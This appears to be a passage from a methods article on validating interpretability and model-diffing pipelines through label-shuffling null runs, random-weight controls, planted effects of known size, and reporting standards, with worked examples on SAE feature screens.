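Pope and colleagues came close to such a test with a model altered to forget Harry Potter. In the largest prompt collection, none of the 135 descriptions passed in any of three runs, and they conclude that the pipeline doesn't report differences when there are none. But with only three runs, the error rate could still be as high as 63%. The comparison also wasn't a true null, since the same altered model gave an average of ten validated descriptions in another prompt collection.

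The two sets of responses should differ in every incidental way that the real sets do, such as the date, software and hardware. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared graphs of which SAE features are active together before and after further training in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. Rebuilding a graph on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as retraining the model with a new seed. Some of their original comparisons had mixed GPU types, and they withdrew a finding about longer training because its effect turned out to be no larger than the change from switching GPU type.

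Chen and colleagues' main null is a rerun of the same training with a new seed. Two reruns of supervised fine-tuning differed from each other by 0.034 to 0.038 on their scale, while the fine-tuned models differed from the original by 0.057 to 0.061. More than half of the apparent change could therefore have come from random variation between training runs. A researcher who wants to attribute a behaviour to the training data, and not just to one altered model, needs this null as well. It takes many training runs, because k reruns can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1). Chen and colleagues had four reruns, so the lowest p-value they could get was 0.2, even though the original model's distance from the reruns was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns.

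### Shuffling by item hides the clustering fault

In the sentiment screen, a researcher can create a null run by shuffling the labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes permutation tests as tests of exchangeability, and labels aren't exchangeable between sentences when every sentence in a review has the same label. The problems a null run can detect therefore depend on whether the researcher shuffles labels between sentences or whole reviews.

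Suppose again that each review has ten sentences and one label, and that a feature's activity has a correlation of 0.3 between sentences in the same review. The design effect in the real data is then 3.7. It stays at 3.7 if the researcher shuffles labels between whole reviews, because the sentences in a review still share a label. Shuffling labels sentence by sentence makes the labels within a review unrelated, so the correlations cancel out on average and the design effect falls to 1.

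A test that ignores which review each sentence came from assumes a design effect of 1, so it looks perfectly calibrated when the researcher shuffles by sentence. Shuffling by review gives z a standard deviation of √3.7, or about 1.9, rather than 1. If all 32,768 features had this correlation and the researcher applied Bonferroni at 5% to the undivided data, about one run in twenty would produce a false discovery after shuffling by sentence, but every run would produce about 400 after shuffling by review.

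The researcher has to shuffle the labels before splitting the data. If sentences from the same review are in both halves, shuffling each half separately gives them unrelated labels. A chance association in the selection half then no longer carries over to the test half, so the leak is absent from the null run but still present in the real analysis.

Shuffling whole clusters works only if the labels vary between clusters. In the model comparison, both models answer every prompt, so each template has the same mix of labels and shuffling them between templates changes nothing. The researcher can instead decide at random, for each template, whether to swap the two models' names on all its prompts, as in the sign-flip test. Swapping the names separately for each prompt would hide the clustering again. Comparing a model with itself would also hide it, because the prompts from a template would then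 have no real difference to share.

*Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* also covers shuffling labels within clusters, which can suit data where labels vary within them. This shuffling would change nothing in the sentiment screen if all sentences in a review had the same label. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) gives examples from other fields where only some rearrangements are allowed, such as genetic studies that shuffle traits only locally because the population has subgroups.

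### A published audit with 50,000 null runs

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests its screening pipeline, JANUS, unusually thoroughly. JANUS screens for properties of questions that go with a higher or lower error rate in a language model. On one half of the data, it compares the real properties with decoys, properties whose yes/no values have been shuffled across questions. A property that passes must then show an error-rate difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction on the other half.

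They shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times for each of three datasets and ran JANUS on the results. The decoy step nominally limits the estimated share of false discoveries to 10%, but it selected something in 9.9% to 23.0% of null runs. Since all the null hypotheses were true, those figures are also its FDR. BH at 10% selected something in 4.6% to 6.6%. Much of the excess came from using too few decoys. On the worst dataset, raising the number from 100 to 1,000 reduced the rate from 22.6% to 9.8%. The check on the second half lowered the final rates to between 2.6% and 8.5% with decoys, and to about 1.5% with BH.

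These numbers apply to exchangeable questions, an assumption Repantis and colleagues acknowledge for their permutation tests. They shuffled the errors within each half separately, so their null runs could not have revealed a leak between related questions.

Shuffling can also test a matching rule. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between SAEs trained with different seeds and tested whether the effect of switching off a feature carried over to its match. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of 4,608 randomly matched pairs did. A researcher who matches descriptions to a catalogue could likewise assign them at random. If the catalogue entries still pass, their small p-values don't support their wording.

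### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks by giving a network random weights and checking whether the analysis still produces findings.

One of its experiments resembles the sentiment screen. For each layer of BERT, an older language model, a simple classifier (a probe) predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

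Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. For 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge where in a text the feature was active. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. They were near chance in a control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise at each occurrence. Despite the similar scores, features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

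A random network still receives the words. If one of its features is active on "terrible", that feature really is associated with negative reviews, so reporting it is not an error. Random weights therefore can't be used to estimate the FWER of the sentiment screen. They are the right control for the stronger claim that the network learned to represent sentiment.

Researchers can also randomise the SAE and leave the network alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed parts of SAEs at or near random values during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to a model's knowledge, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used a random dictionary to check a study of clinical trials. Predictions of whether a trial would be completed were 1.8 percentage points more accurate with the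 SAE than with the random dictionary, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to +4.9. Individual SAE features did match attributes of the trials better than random features did.

A random control can also expose a biased judge. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), five judging models gave the label "confusion" in six of seven cases when a randomly chosen feature was amplified. Amplifying the feature had only made the text incoherent, and the judges mislabelled this as confusion, an error that repeated sample splitting would not have revealed.

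### Planting effects of known size

A pipeline that never reports anything passes every null run, so the researcher also has to measure power. This can't be done on real comparisons, because nobody has a complete list of the true differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluation scores only the differences a method reports, not the ones it misses.

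Repantis and colleagues simulated data in which one property raised the error rate from 40% by a known amount. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed that property, next to the false-report rates from the null runs.

| Dataset imitated | Questions in each half | Null runs with a confirmed finding | Planted 5 points | Planted 10 points | Planted 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled table lookups | 80 and 80 | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
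| MuSiQue | 75 and 75 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 55 and 60 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

A difference had to be 36 to 47 points to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. JANUS found nothing in the real MuSiQue and LongBench v2 data, but with so little power, that result provides almost no evidence about moderate effects.

In the model comparison, the planted personas of Pope and colleagues had very strong effects, with an average AUC of 0.94. A researcher could measure power for weaker effects by giving the persona instruction for only a fraction f of the altered model's responses. If the other responses are unchanged, the expected AUC is 0.5 + 0.44f. A single discovery among 135 candidates needs an AUC of about 0.64, so f must be about a third for even a 50% chance of passing. This estimate is optimistic because the persona would also appear in only a third of the examples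 given to the model that writes the description. The planted effects should also vary between templates, because an effect that is identical everywhere is easier to detect than most real ones.

Planted runs can reveal errors that null runs miss. In regression, for example, the screening assumption fails when the selection step drops a relevant variable, which cannot happen with shuffled labels because no variable is relevant. The researcher should therefore count false discoveries in planted runs too, though candidates correlated with the planted one may be truly associated with the label.

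A screen of SAE features can miss a concept because no feature represents it, and more splits will not fix this. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. Three types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly those active most often. The fourth recovered 43%. If real activations behave similarly, SAEs trained on them may lack features for rare concepts.

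### What a report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report their null controls, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims. For a split-based screen, readers need the eight facts listed in the table, which uses invented entries for a sentiment screen with 410 reviews.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Family | All 32,768 features of a frozen SAE, each tested for a difference in average activity between positive and negative reviews |
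| Splitting unit | Whole reviews, 205 in each half |
| Number of splits | 800, from a seed published in advance |
| Combination rule | Bonferroni over the 50 features chosen in each split, then twice the median |
| Error rate | FWER of 5% |
| Spread of p-values over splits | For each feature, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the share of splits with a corrected p-value of 0.025 or less |
| Null runs | Labels shuffled between reviews before splitting; 1 of 200 runs gave a discovery, so the rate is at most 2.4% with 95% confidence |
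| Effect sizes | Difference in activity with a 95% interval from 100 further reviews, and the smallest planted effect found in 80% of runs |

The effect sizes come from further reviews because averaging over many splits brings back the selection bias that a single split avoids. If a feature is selected for testing in every split, its average effect over the test halves is almost exactly its effect in the full dataset, which is also what led to its selection.
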